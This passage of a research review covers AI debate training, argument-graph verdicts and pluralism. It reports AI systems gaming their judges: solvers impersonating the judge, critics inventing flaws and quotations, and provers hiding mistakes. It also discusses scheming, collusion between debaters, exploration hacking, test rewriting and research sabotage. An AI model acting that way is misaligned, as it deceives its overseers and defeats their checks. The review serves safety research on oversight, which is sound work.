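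2. For each of those answers, save the chain of thought and ask for a short explanation. Then have the model defend the same answer against an opponent. All three texts now concern the same decision.
3. Show each reader one of the texts, chosen at random, with the original instructions hidden and the same time limit. Ask which of four possible influences decided the answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.
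4. Include cases where the cue was present but made no difference, perhaps because the professor preferred an answer the model would have chosen anyway. An opponent that blames the professor every time would then mislead readers in these cases.

Researchers should also record whether each text clearly names the cue as the cause, using the strict criterion from the DeepSeek study. This would distinguish cases where the text omits the cause from cases where readers overlook it. A fourth group could read the model's answers to neutral questions, to show whether any benefit comes from the opponent or just from asking for more detail. Researchers could vary whether the opponent sees the full instructions, because it can hardly point out a cue it hasn't been shown.

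Two studies have already run parts of this test. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), people had to choose which of four earlier steps in a model's reasoning had caused a later one. The researchers knew the right answer because removing that step changed what the model wrote next. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw different kinds of explanation, including full reasoning and summaries, and said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. With a planted cause, researchers could check whether people who say yes have understood.

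The same design can test whether readers find errors. The logic puzzles that Wu and colleagues used suit this test because researchers can check every step. Researchers could alter one step in a model's solution, let the model continue, and keep the cases where its final answer changed. Readers would then try to mark the faulty step. If each reader judged one case, about 100 readers per format would probably be enough to detect a rise in the share who find it from 40% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take nearly 400 per format.

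Debate will probably expose planted errors better than hidden cues, because an opponent can find an error in the text but can often only guess what influenced the model. If so, a debate transcript would be good for checking an argument but poor for finding out why the model made it. A clear advantage in exposing hidden cues, without more false accusations, would be the first strong evidence that debate also helps people inspect the model's reasoning.

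## Can a verdict be calculated from arguments that people can challenge?

A debate transcript can leave out whatever decided the answer, because nothing forces the answer to follow from the stated reasons. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduces argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, which use a fixed formula to calculate the verdict instead of letting the language model give it. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one, and the formula uses these scores to calculate whether the claim counts as true. A user who disagrees with an argument can change its score and see the new verdict.

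### From arguments to a number

The arguments form an argument graph, in which each one supports or attacks either the claim or another argument. The formal name is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, written ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩:

- A is the set of arguments, including the claim itself.
- R⁻ is the set of attacks, each a pair in which the first argument attacks the second.
- R⁺ is the set of supports. No pair can be both an attack and a support.
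- τ (tau) gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1, which represents its strength before anyone considers the other arguments.

In an ArgLLM, the graph is a tree with the claim at the top. A scoring rule works up from the bottom, where each argument's final strength is simply its base score. Freedman and colleagues mainly use a rule called DF-QuAD, which handles every other argument as follows:

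1. Combine the strengths of its supporters, s₁ to sₘ, into s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ). If there are no supporters, s = 0.
2. Combine the strengths of its attackers, a₁ to aₙ, into a in the same way.
3. Call the argument's own base score v. If s is at least as large as a, the final strength is v + (1 − v)(s − a). If a is larger, it is v − v(a − s).

Suppose an ArgLLM is judging the claim that closing a street to cars will make its neighbourhood's air cleaner, starting from a neutral strength of 0.5. The supporting argument, that cars cause most of the pollution there, has a score of 0.8. The attacking argument, that drivers will take longer routes through nearby streets, has a score of 0.6. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, and the verdict is true because an ArgLLM accepts any claim above 0.5. If a user removes the supporting argument, the strength falls to 0.5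 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 and the verdict becomes false. If the user instead keeps that argument and adds an objection to the attacking one with a score of 0.5, the attacking argument's strength falls to 0.3 and the claim's rises to 0.75.

The formula treats each supporter as a separate piece of evidence. Two supporters with scores of 0.8 combine to 0.96, even if the second only rewords the first. Sixteen weak supporters at 0.3 narrowly outweigh four strong attackers at 0.7. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this could matter. Its program found sixteen pieces of evidence that a redesigned cancer therapy helps patients and four against. Twelve of the sixteen came from studies in mice, and the therapy had failed its trial in people.

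The choice of formula can also decide the verdict. Another published formula, quadratic energy, adds up the scores on each side. If a neutral claim has one supporter at 0.9 and two attackers at 0.6, DF-QuAD gives it 0.53 and accepts it, while quadratic energy gives it 0.46 and rejects it. There is little evidence about which formula is closer to how people weigh arguments. *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) compared people's judgments with formal rules on twelve graphs, but those rules select sets of acceptable arguments without using scores.

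### What the calculation guarantees

Anyone who has the graph and the formula can recalculate the verdict, so they accurately explain how it was calculated. Corrections also have predictable effects. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument on the claim's side or raising its score never weakens the claim, and adding an argument against the claim or raising its score never strengthens it. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers counts as being on the claim's side.

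In one example, the system rejected a true claim because the model had given a fallacious objection a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict, whereas asking a chatbot to reconsider would not guarantee a correction.

A correction may still have no effect. If one supporter has a score of 1, the combined support is 1 whatever the other scores are, so lowering another supporter's score from 0.8 to 0.1 changes nothing. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

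A bad correction can also change the formula's result as easily as a good one. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, propose argument graphs for labelling data from industrial equipment, where a reviewer can add, change or reject arguments before the system saves a label. In the software they describe, any argument the reviewer adds gets a score of 0.85, however good it is. They warn that the resulting strengths are for comparing options and are not calibrated probabilities. Similarly, a strength of 0.6 for the claim about the street doesn't mean the claim has a 60% chance of being true.

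More importantly, the guarantee covers only what happens after the model has written and scored the arguments. The model that recommends atropine because a senior doctor favours it could write a sound argument for atropine and score it 0.9, then score equally sound arguments for other drugs 0.4. The verdict would follow exactly from those scores, but the graph would not show the doctor's remark. A reader could see which score decided the answer, but not why the model chose that score or which arguments it left out.

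### Where the base scores come from

When a neutral claim has one argument for it and one against, the verdict depends only on which argument the model scored higher. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of producing these scores. The simplest was to ask the model how confident it was in each argument. The other three involved generating ten samples and measuring their consistency. With GPT-4o mini and claims based on common misconceptions, accuracy was 74.8% with the simple question and 51.2%, about the same as guessing, with the worst alternative. Across 36 combinations of model, claims and graph design, the simple question was never significantly worse than the best method. The models were small, and the researchers ran each test only once.

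Even the best of these methods may not measure the quality of an argument well. *ArgBench* (2026) had three open models sort arguments into low, average and high quality. The models scored about 0.25 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect, depending on the model and prompt, although people also disagree about such ratings. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) also suggests that models cannot accurately tell strong arguments from weak ones. *ARGORA* (2026) warns that scores close to 0 or 1 can make the rest of the graph almost irrelevant, so its system averages separate scores for relevance, evidence and logic.

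Small differences in scores may matter even more when a system ranks several options. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose ranking options as an alternative to recommending a single answer. In their simplified medical example, every argument starts at 0.5, and antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, so a slight change to one score could put either treatment first. They say it is unclear whether existing scoring rules keep rankings stable under such changes.

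Training could improve the scores. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes training a scoring model on claims already labelled true, false or uncertain, so that the calculated verdicts match the labels. Another model is then rewarded for writing arguments that lead to the right verdict. On two sets of claims, this method was more accurate than earlier argument-graph methods and was competitive with models that answer directly.

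However, this training mainly rewards scores that produce the right verdict, whether or not they describe the arguments accurately. The scoring model is given the claim and told which side each argument is on. It could learn to recognise true claims and then choose scores to fit, rating the supporting arguments highly even when they are weak. The researchers propose extra training goals that might limit this, such as giving paraphrases of an argument similar scores.

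### Are the verdicts accurate?

Freedman and colleagues' original study used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table shows the average accuracy of the seven models they tested on all three sets. Each graph had one argument for the claim and one against it.

| Method | Common misconceptions | Strategic reasoning | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
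| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Model's confidence in the claim | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Argument graph, claim starts at the model's confidence | 74% | 66% | 58% |

The paper concludes that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain of thought. This is roughly true of the version in the last row, but on average that version was hardly more accurate than the model's confidence alone. When the claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy was 7 to 8 points below chain of thought. Adding a second layer of arguments made little difference. The most accurate version therefore relies heavily on the claim's own base score, and the graph contains no reasons for that score.

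*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, November 2026) compared design choices and found a larger gap and a way to close it. The systems read 2,186 cases from six collections of human debates and discussions and predicted the outcome of each, such as who won a Supreme Court case or whether Wikipedia editors kept an article.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
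| ArgLLM, one layer of arguments | 65.7% |
| Direct answer from a language model | 74.4% |
| Chain of thought | 75.6% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| New graph method, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.8% |
| New graph method, claim starts at the decision model's score | 78.4% |
| Language model reads the same graph and decides | 75.1% |

The new method writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. It also separates two questions that an ArgLLM combines in one score: whether an argument is sound and whether it really supports or attacks its target. With these changes, a graph that started at 0.5 was about as accurate as a direct answer.

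The best result again depended on starting scores from a decision model that returns a number for each possible answer but no explanation. Adding the argument graph to this model improved accuracy by 1.4 points, or 31 cases. The arguments helped most when the model's confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

The last two rows are better evidence for using a formula. On this task, the language model was 3.3 points less accurate than the formula when it used its own judgment on the same arguments, scores and starting number.

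Fact-checking with evidence from the web gave different results. On one set of claims, an earlier argument-graph method reached 62.3% accuracy, while a language model that only read the same evidence reached 78.0%. Han and colleagues did better by using a graph to mark which conflicting pieces of evidence to accept and then letting a language model decide. This raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% on another set of claims. But this approach gives up the main guarantee, because the verdict no longer follows from the graph.

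### Correcting one case or many

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns ArgLLMs into an interactive website. For a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", it draws the graph and gives each argument a slider for its base score. Users can add supporting and attacking arguments, upload documents as sources, or type new information into a chat for the system to turn into arguments. They can also choose among three scoring rules.

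The website allows only two layers of arguments, to avoid overloading users. Even so, the claim and each first-layer argument can have four supporters and four attackers, so the largest graph contains 72 arguments besides the claim. A correction applies only to the current graph, so the model may make the same mistake again.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed to make corrections last. It uses official guidelines to build a reusable graph of arguments for each possible decision. Every argument has conditions, such as the patient's age or tumour location. For a particular patient, the system removes the arguments whose conditions don't apply and calculates a score from the rest. If a user corrects an argument in the shared graph, the change affects every later patient to whom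 it applies.

The team tested ArgEval on nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, with 360 invented patients. The correct recommendations came from a set of rules that an oncologist had reviewed. Depending on the model and settings, 44% to 88% of ArgEval's scores matched these recommendations, compared with 86% and 88% for the two language models when asked directly.

The researchers then examined one patient for whom a version with moderate results had rated surgery and a 30-session course of radiotherapy too highly. They adjusted the scores of the radiotherapy arguments and clarified the descriptions of two facts the system needed to judge surgery. With these changes, the share of matching scores across all patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 of the 3,240 recommendations.

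This shows that a single correction can fix many cases, but the test made that unusually easy. The patients were combinations of only five characteristics, so many of them shared the same problem. The scoring was also lenient. A treatment that scored just below 0.5 counted as correct whether the right label was "not recommended" or "maybe recommended", and the researchers had lowered the radiotherapy score for their chosen patient to just below 0.5. But the ranking of treatments also improved, so lenient scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

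A mistaken correction would spread just as widely. To guard against this, Akhtar and Freeman propose a permanent record of each reviewer's changes and the scores before and after them. Someone who later finds a bad label could then trace it to the change that caused it.

### Few tests with users

Researchers have barely tested whether people can use these graphs to find and correct mistakes. Freedman and colleagues were still planning human evaluations, the ArgLLM-App paper reports none, and the ArgEval team leaves them to future work. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, list basic open questions, including whether inspecting and correcting a graph takes longer than doing the work without it, and whether people make fewer errors with the system than they or the AI would make alone.

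Vink and colleagues came closer to a user test by showing GroundWork to four experts, in consulting, product development, law and immunology, during guided video calls of about an hour. The program lets people edit an argument graph built from their documents. When they change the graph, a language model writes a new judgment, with no fixed scoring formula. The study did not measure the experts' performance or compare the program with other tools.

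The experts liked pointing to a particular claim or piece of evidence instead of responding to a whole answer. But even when they knew that a source supported a claim, they still had to decide how much weight to give it. The lawyer looked at how recent a ruling was and which court had made it, while the immunologist wanted to know whether a paper had passed peer review. A base score combines all these considerations into one number, so a user who lowers it because a study is old can't tell whether the model had already lowered it for the same reason.

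The consultant worried instead that letting a program sort through documents meant losing some control, as well as a way of coming to understand them. People who haven't worked through the sources are less likely to notice that an important argument is missing, which could make a graph harder to challenge.

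## Does training models through debate make them behave better?

A user who corrects an argument graph changes the verdict, but not the language model that wrote the arguments. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train the model itself. The judge's verdict becomes the reward, so a critic that exposes wrong answers should reduce the reward for giving them.

### How a critic changes the reward

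Suppose a model writes two solutions to a mathematics problem, and an AI judge votes on each solution eight times. The reward is the share of votes in favour. Without a critic, a correct but clumsy solution gets six votes, for a reward of 0.75, and a wrong but confident one gets seven, for 0.875. Training then favours the wrong solution. Now suppose a critic points out the mistake, and the wrong solution drops to two votes. The critic also complains unfairly about the correct solution, which drops to five. The wrong solution's reward is then 0.25 and the correct one's is 0.625, so training favours the correct solution despite the unfair complaint.

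The critic can be a copy of the same model, trained to win the votes the solver loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to programs that mastered Go and chess by playing against themselves. Each player always faces an opponent of about its own strength, and the game gets harder as both improve.

Training a model against a judge without a critic can raise the judge's approval without making the model more accurate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained two small models on grade-school mathematics, using rewards from AI judges that saw each solution but not the right answer. With the smaller model and one of the weaker judges, the judge's approval of solutions to new problems rose from 68% to 100%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a stronger judge, the same model's accuracy stayed at 33%, but by late in training the judge was accepting 47% of wrong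 solutions, up from 16%. One wrong solution that this judge accepted, written by the larger model, was correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

None of Wang's twelve pairings of model and judge raised accuracy by more than four points. When the reward was based on the correct answers instead of the judge, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so it could have learned more from a better reward. The smaller model's gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance.

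Wang also found that judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones at the start were harder to fool at the end. Wang therefore questions the common view that judge hacking depends mainly on how far the model surpasses its judge. But twelve pairings were too few to separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of its lead over the model, and only one judge was smaller than the model it assessed.

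### Early attempts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, showed that debate training can help a judge. An earlier attempt, described in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had not significantly improved accuracy. Arnesen's team trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, although their rewards never depended on the right answers. Similar training also made consultants more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

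After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Their success with the trained judge was also a much poorer predictor of their success with another judge, probably because they had learned what appealed to one particular judge.

The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 77% with debate. Debates that ended after the opening speeches, before anyone could reply, worked just as well. Seeing a case for each answer apparently helped the judge more than hearing the debaters refute each other. Each debater was assigned an answer to defend, so half of the training went into defending wrong answers. The experiment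 measured whether debates became more useful to a judge, not whether a model's own answers became more truthful.

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Their method repeats two steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict which solutions to school mathematics problems are right.
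2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The next verifier then trains on these solutions too.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions, whereas training only for right answers had produced solutions that people found hard to check. But they also became worse at checking the sneaky solutions, so the method also produced a model that was better at hiding mistakes.

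The helpful solutions were correct less often than those of a model trained only for accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this loss by having a second model rewrite finished solutions to make them easier to check. This preserved accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

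Prover-verifier games need problems with known answers, whereas debate is supposed to work without them. The games also don't aim to reveal how a model thinks. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a legible solution lets a reader check whether it is right, regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

The best evidence that debate training can improve a model's own answers comes from a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

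The solver wrote a solution, the critic wrote a short critique, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. One model learned to be both solver and critic. In a longer version, the solver could also reply to the critique. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with the judge but no critic, and with an answer key in place of the judge. The accuracy figures below are for problems the model had not trained on.

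| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | As training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Training with the answer key beat training with the judge alone by 4.7 points, and debate gained 2.1 of those points, or about 45%. This percentage is rough because there were only three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate, and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher than the judge's alone, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

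A gain of two points is small. It matters more that, with debate, training past the peak lowered accuracy only slightly. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and may keep training long after it has started to fall.

Kenton and colleagues found the reason by comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key. Agreement steadily worsened without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

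When the team used only a fifth of the problems for training, the progress of the model trained with an answer key carried over poorly to new ones. Learning to persuade the judge carried over better, perhaps because a phrase that fools the judge on one problem can work on all of them, while solving a geometry problem teaches little about probability.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Debate worked better, but the solver learned more slowly. The team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

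The judge never saw the players' private reasoning. The reward depended only on the visible text, apart from a penalty for omitting the private reasoning or formatting it wrongly. The judge also ruled only on the final answer, so a critic could find a real flaw in the solution's steps without showing that the solver should lose. The experiment therefore gave the model no direct incentive to make its private reasoning more honest or its explanation more faithful.

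### Critics hack the judge too

In early runs without a length limit, the critic's replies grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that their solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the solver cannot learn from the reward.

The researchers solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words worked about equally well. But a short limit makes it harder for the critic to explain a subtle error, which is when the judge most needs help. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

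Even with the limit, the critic was not honest. It was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did. Sometimes it found steps the solver had skipped. At other times it quibbled over the wording of the problem or insisted in capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Critics with more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

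Kenton and colleagues accept some of this. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible for a client, guilty or not, because a developer would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. Their argument holds as long as false accusations hurt right answers less than true accusations hurt wrong ones.

Getting a judge to accept the truth was surprisingly hard. In a side experiment, the researchers trained a critic with the answer key. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect the judge was too erratic or too hard to persuade. Whether truth has an advantage in debate, as Irving and colleagues hoped, therefore depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

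### Weaker judges and models told to mislead

To test a less capable judge, the team stopped it from reasoning before it voted and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge much faster than the normal one. A critique helped. Letting the solver reply, which had added nothing with the normal judge, helped more and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

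The debates themselves got worse. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver's replies also used capital letters and accusations. The solver's answers still improved, which is encouraging, but the transcripts would often mislead someone reading them to learn about the mathematics.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and its responses sometimes mentioned that they were supposed to be wrong. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy recovered to about the usual level. With the weakened judge, accuracy recovered even when the researchers also told the critic to mislead the judge, although the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them.

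This recovery is only weak evidence for debate, because the solver also recovered without a critic. Any reward that mostly favours right answers can apparently overcome an instruction to give wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in earlier training might be harder to correct, particularly if it gave right answers during training and pursued the goal afterwards.

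### Why other experiments gave different results

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but hacking got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final speech.

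The two teams observed partly different kinds of hacking. In Google DeepMind's runs without a critic, the solver tricked the judge into accepting wrong answers, which directly rewards mistakes. In the debates run by Wells's team, the critic tricked the judge into rejecting right answers. A solver can still learn from such verdicts if correct solutions win more votes than wrong ones, such as two out of eight compared with none. This probably explains how accuracy could rise while the judge's verdicts got worse. Learning would stop if the critic became persuasive enough to win every vote.

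Several differences in set-up could explain why the critic did more damage in one experiment than in the other. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the task. Wells's team used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, so they had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) to make it less capable. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can gain more from bluffing. Kenton's team also used more capable models. But the word limit in Kenton's experiment may matter most, because the team's own critic took over without it. The critic also had the last word in Google DeepMind's main experiment, so that can't be the whole explanation.

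Carro and colleagues describe debate as a promising way to train models but consider judge hacking an unsolved problem. That seems right, since both sets of results show that a critic can improve the solver's answers and will exploit the judge if it can.

A third study raises doubts about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training without changing any model. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if, say, the solver always submitted the best-scoring of ten solutions and the critic always answered with the most damaging of ten critiques.

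On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the decline. A reply from the solver raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Debate also did better than a comparable amount of extra thinking on the programming problems and puzzles, so more computing power doesn't explain the gain. For proofs, extra thinking worked better.

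However, choosing the most damaging critiques did not help the solver measurably more than using ordinary ones did. In Google DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, debates with a critic that never changed were no better than having no critic. Kenton's team concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver.

Both findings could be correct. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions tests a critic far less than thousands of training steps, during which the solver can discover what a fixed critic misses. The picking is also done separately for each question, so it can't produce a trick that fools the judge on every question, such as impersonating the judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges both limits. Its main analysis also used only 28 questions, and the effect of a better critic may have been too small to detect. If an untrained critic is enough, developers could avoid much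 of the hacking by never rewarding the critic for winning.

### From winning debates to a safe system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Irving and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where the main danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four premises and fails if any of them is false.

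| Premise | What could make it false | Have training experiments tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found close to the best way to play the debate game | The model avoids a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it | Slightly: Google DeepMind's players stopped improving, but this doesn't show that they had found the best strategies |
| A model that plays this well gives mostly correct answers | Neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, or judges share a bias | Partly, for competition mathematics with an AI judge |
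| The model stays about as accurate in use | It meets new kinds of task, or behaved well only because it was in training | No |
| The remaining errors cannot cause serious harm | A few well-placed errors are enough for sabotage | No |

Exploration hacking is the danger listed for the first premise. A critic might be able to win by revealing a method for catching sabotage, but never try that critique in order to keep the method hidden from people, so training could never reward it. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Kenton's team matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against one another and found that neither side clearly improved after about 40% of the run, a pattern that a model holding back might also produce.

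The second premise requires a form of debate that works even when neither side can locate an error. For this, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which Google DeepMind did not test. Guan and Hou trained language models with it in *When Debate Fails* (2026) and reported misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory.

It also requires good human judgment. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI model that simulates human judges. The judges would have to be accurate enough and the model would have to simulate them accurately, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be among the hardest parts of the case. Liu and colleagues found that people who based their verdicts on physical evidence tended to judge debates more accurately, though the sample was small and a dispute about a research plan may not offer such concrete evidence.

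To satisfy the third premise, the developer would keep using debates to assess the agent's actions for as long as it was in use, and would regularly retrain it on the verdicts. The agent would work in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then hand over a research paper. A version of the model trained to check papers would debate each paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time.

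The fourth premise depends on how many errors the agent makes. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in a session, and sabotage would take five bad ones. With an error rate of 1%, it would take about ten bad actions, which is more than enough. With a rate of 0.1%, it would take about one, which is too few. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. The rate also has to hold for each session separately, so the company would reset the data centre between sessions to stop the agent from building on earlier errors. The debate-trained model at Google DeepMind still got a quarter of its problems wrong, though these were deliberately difficult and a wrong answer in mathematics is not sabotage.

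Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment researchers too often write safety cases to justify a system that already exists. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

### Correct answers and good behaviour

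The safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers. This makes honesty measurable but leaves out much of what people usually mean by the word. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake isn't lying, and a model can mislead people with true statements, for instance by reporting only the experiments that worked. Buhl and colleagues recognise this gap, and list the step from honest answers to aligned behaviour among the problems still to solve.

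Mathematics scores are even weaker evidence about scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, because a scheming model would have good reason to solve its training problems correctly. Debate could also fail if both players shared a hidden goal, because they could collude to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore intend debate training for models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

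Kenton and colleagues make an indirect case that debate training improves behaviour. A coding agent might discover that it can pass its tests by rewriting them. If training rewards this often enough, the agent may learn more generally that breaking the rules is acceptable if it gets results. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Kenton's paper cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that observed it in models that had learned to hack their rewards. A critic that caught the rewritten tests could prevent the agent from learning this broader lesson.

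Debate could plausibly improve behaviour this way, but the experiment tested only the first step, whether debate reduces reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues did not compare how their models behaved outside mathematics, and they leave deception, flattery and scheming to future work. They also expect debate to be harder on tasks without clear right answers, where a judge may struggle to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

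Debate training may also teach bad habits of its own. The same model played both roles, so while it learned to solve problems honestly, it was also rewarded for inventing flaws in correct work. Discarding the critic's speeches after training doesn't remove what the model learned by writing them. If a model rewarded for cheating on one task can start cheating on others, a model rewarded for bluffing as a critic might start bluffing in other tasks too. Giving each role different instructions may keep the critic's habits out of the solver's work, but nobody has checked. Training the critic as a separate model would reduce the risk but take about twice the memory.

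## Do answers that set out several value perspectives serve more people?

Google DeepMind's researchers could tell that debate training had improved their model because every problem had a correct answer. The question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets may not have a correct answer, even if everyone agrees on the facts. A judge who picks a winner in that debate may only be expressing a preference. Alignment on such questions has to concern how a model treats people who reasonably disagree, not just whether its answer is right.

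### Three ways to represent disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds of pluralism in AI models. In Overton pluralism, a model covers every reasonable view; in steerable pluralism, it follows a specified view; and in distributional pluralism, it gives each view as often as a particular population does.

Suppose 50% of residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe all three positions to everyone who asked, and a steerable model would argue from whichever priority the user named. If asked 100 times, a distributional model would recommend the first position about 50 times, the second about 30 times, and the third about 20 times. That is useful for simulating a survey, but each resident would see only one position.

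A model can also match a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures gets both groups badly wrong but still matches the overall share of 50%.

### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for answers that aim at Overton pluralism:

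- Coverage = views in the answer that people hold ÷ all the views people hold
- Validity = views in the answer that people hold ÷ all the views in the answer

If people hold five views and a model lists four of them plus four that nobody holds, coverage is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and validity is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Either measure is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A model that lists every position it can generate may reach high coverage, while one that gives a single popular view has perfect validity but a coverage of 0.2.

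Both measures depend on how researchers count views. Two of the eight views might be the same position in different words, so researchers have to remove duplicates before counting. They also have to decide whose views make up the five.

### How much do models cover?

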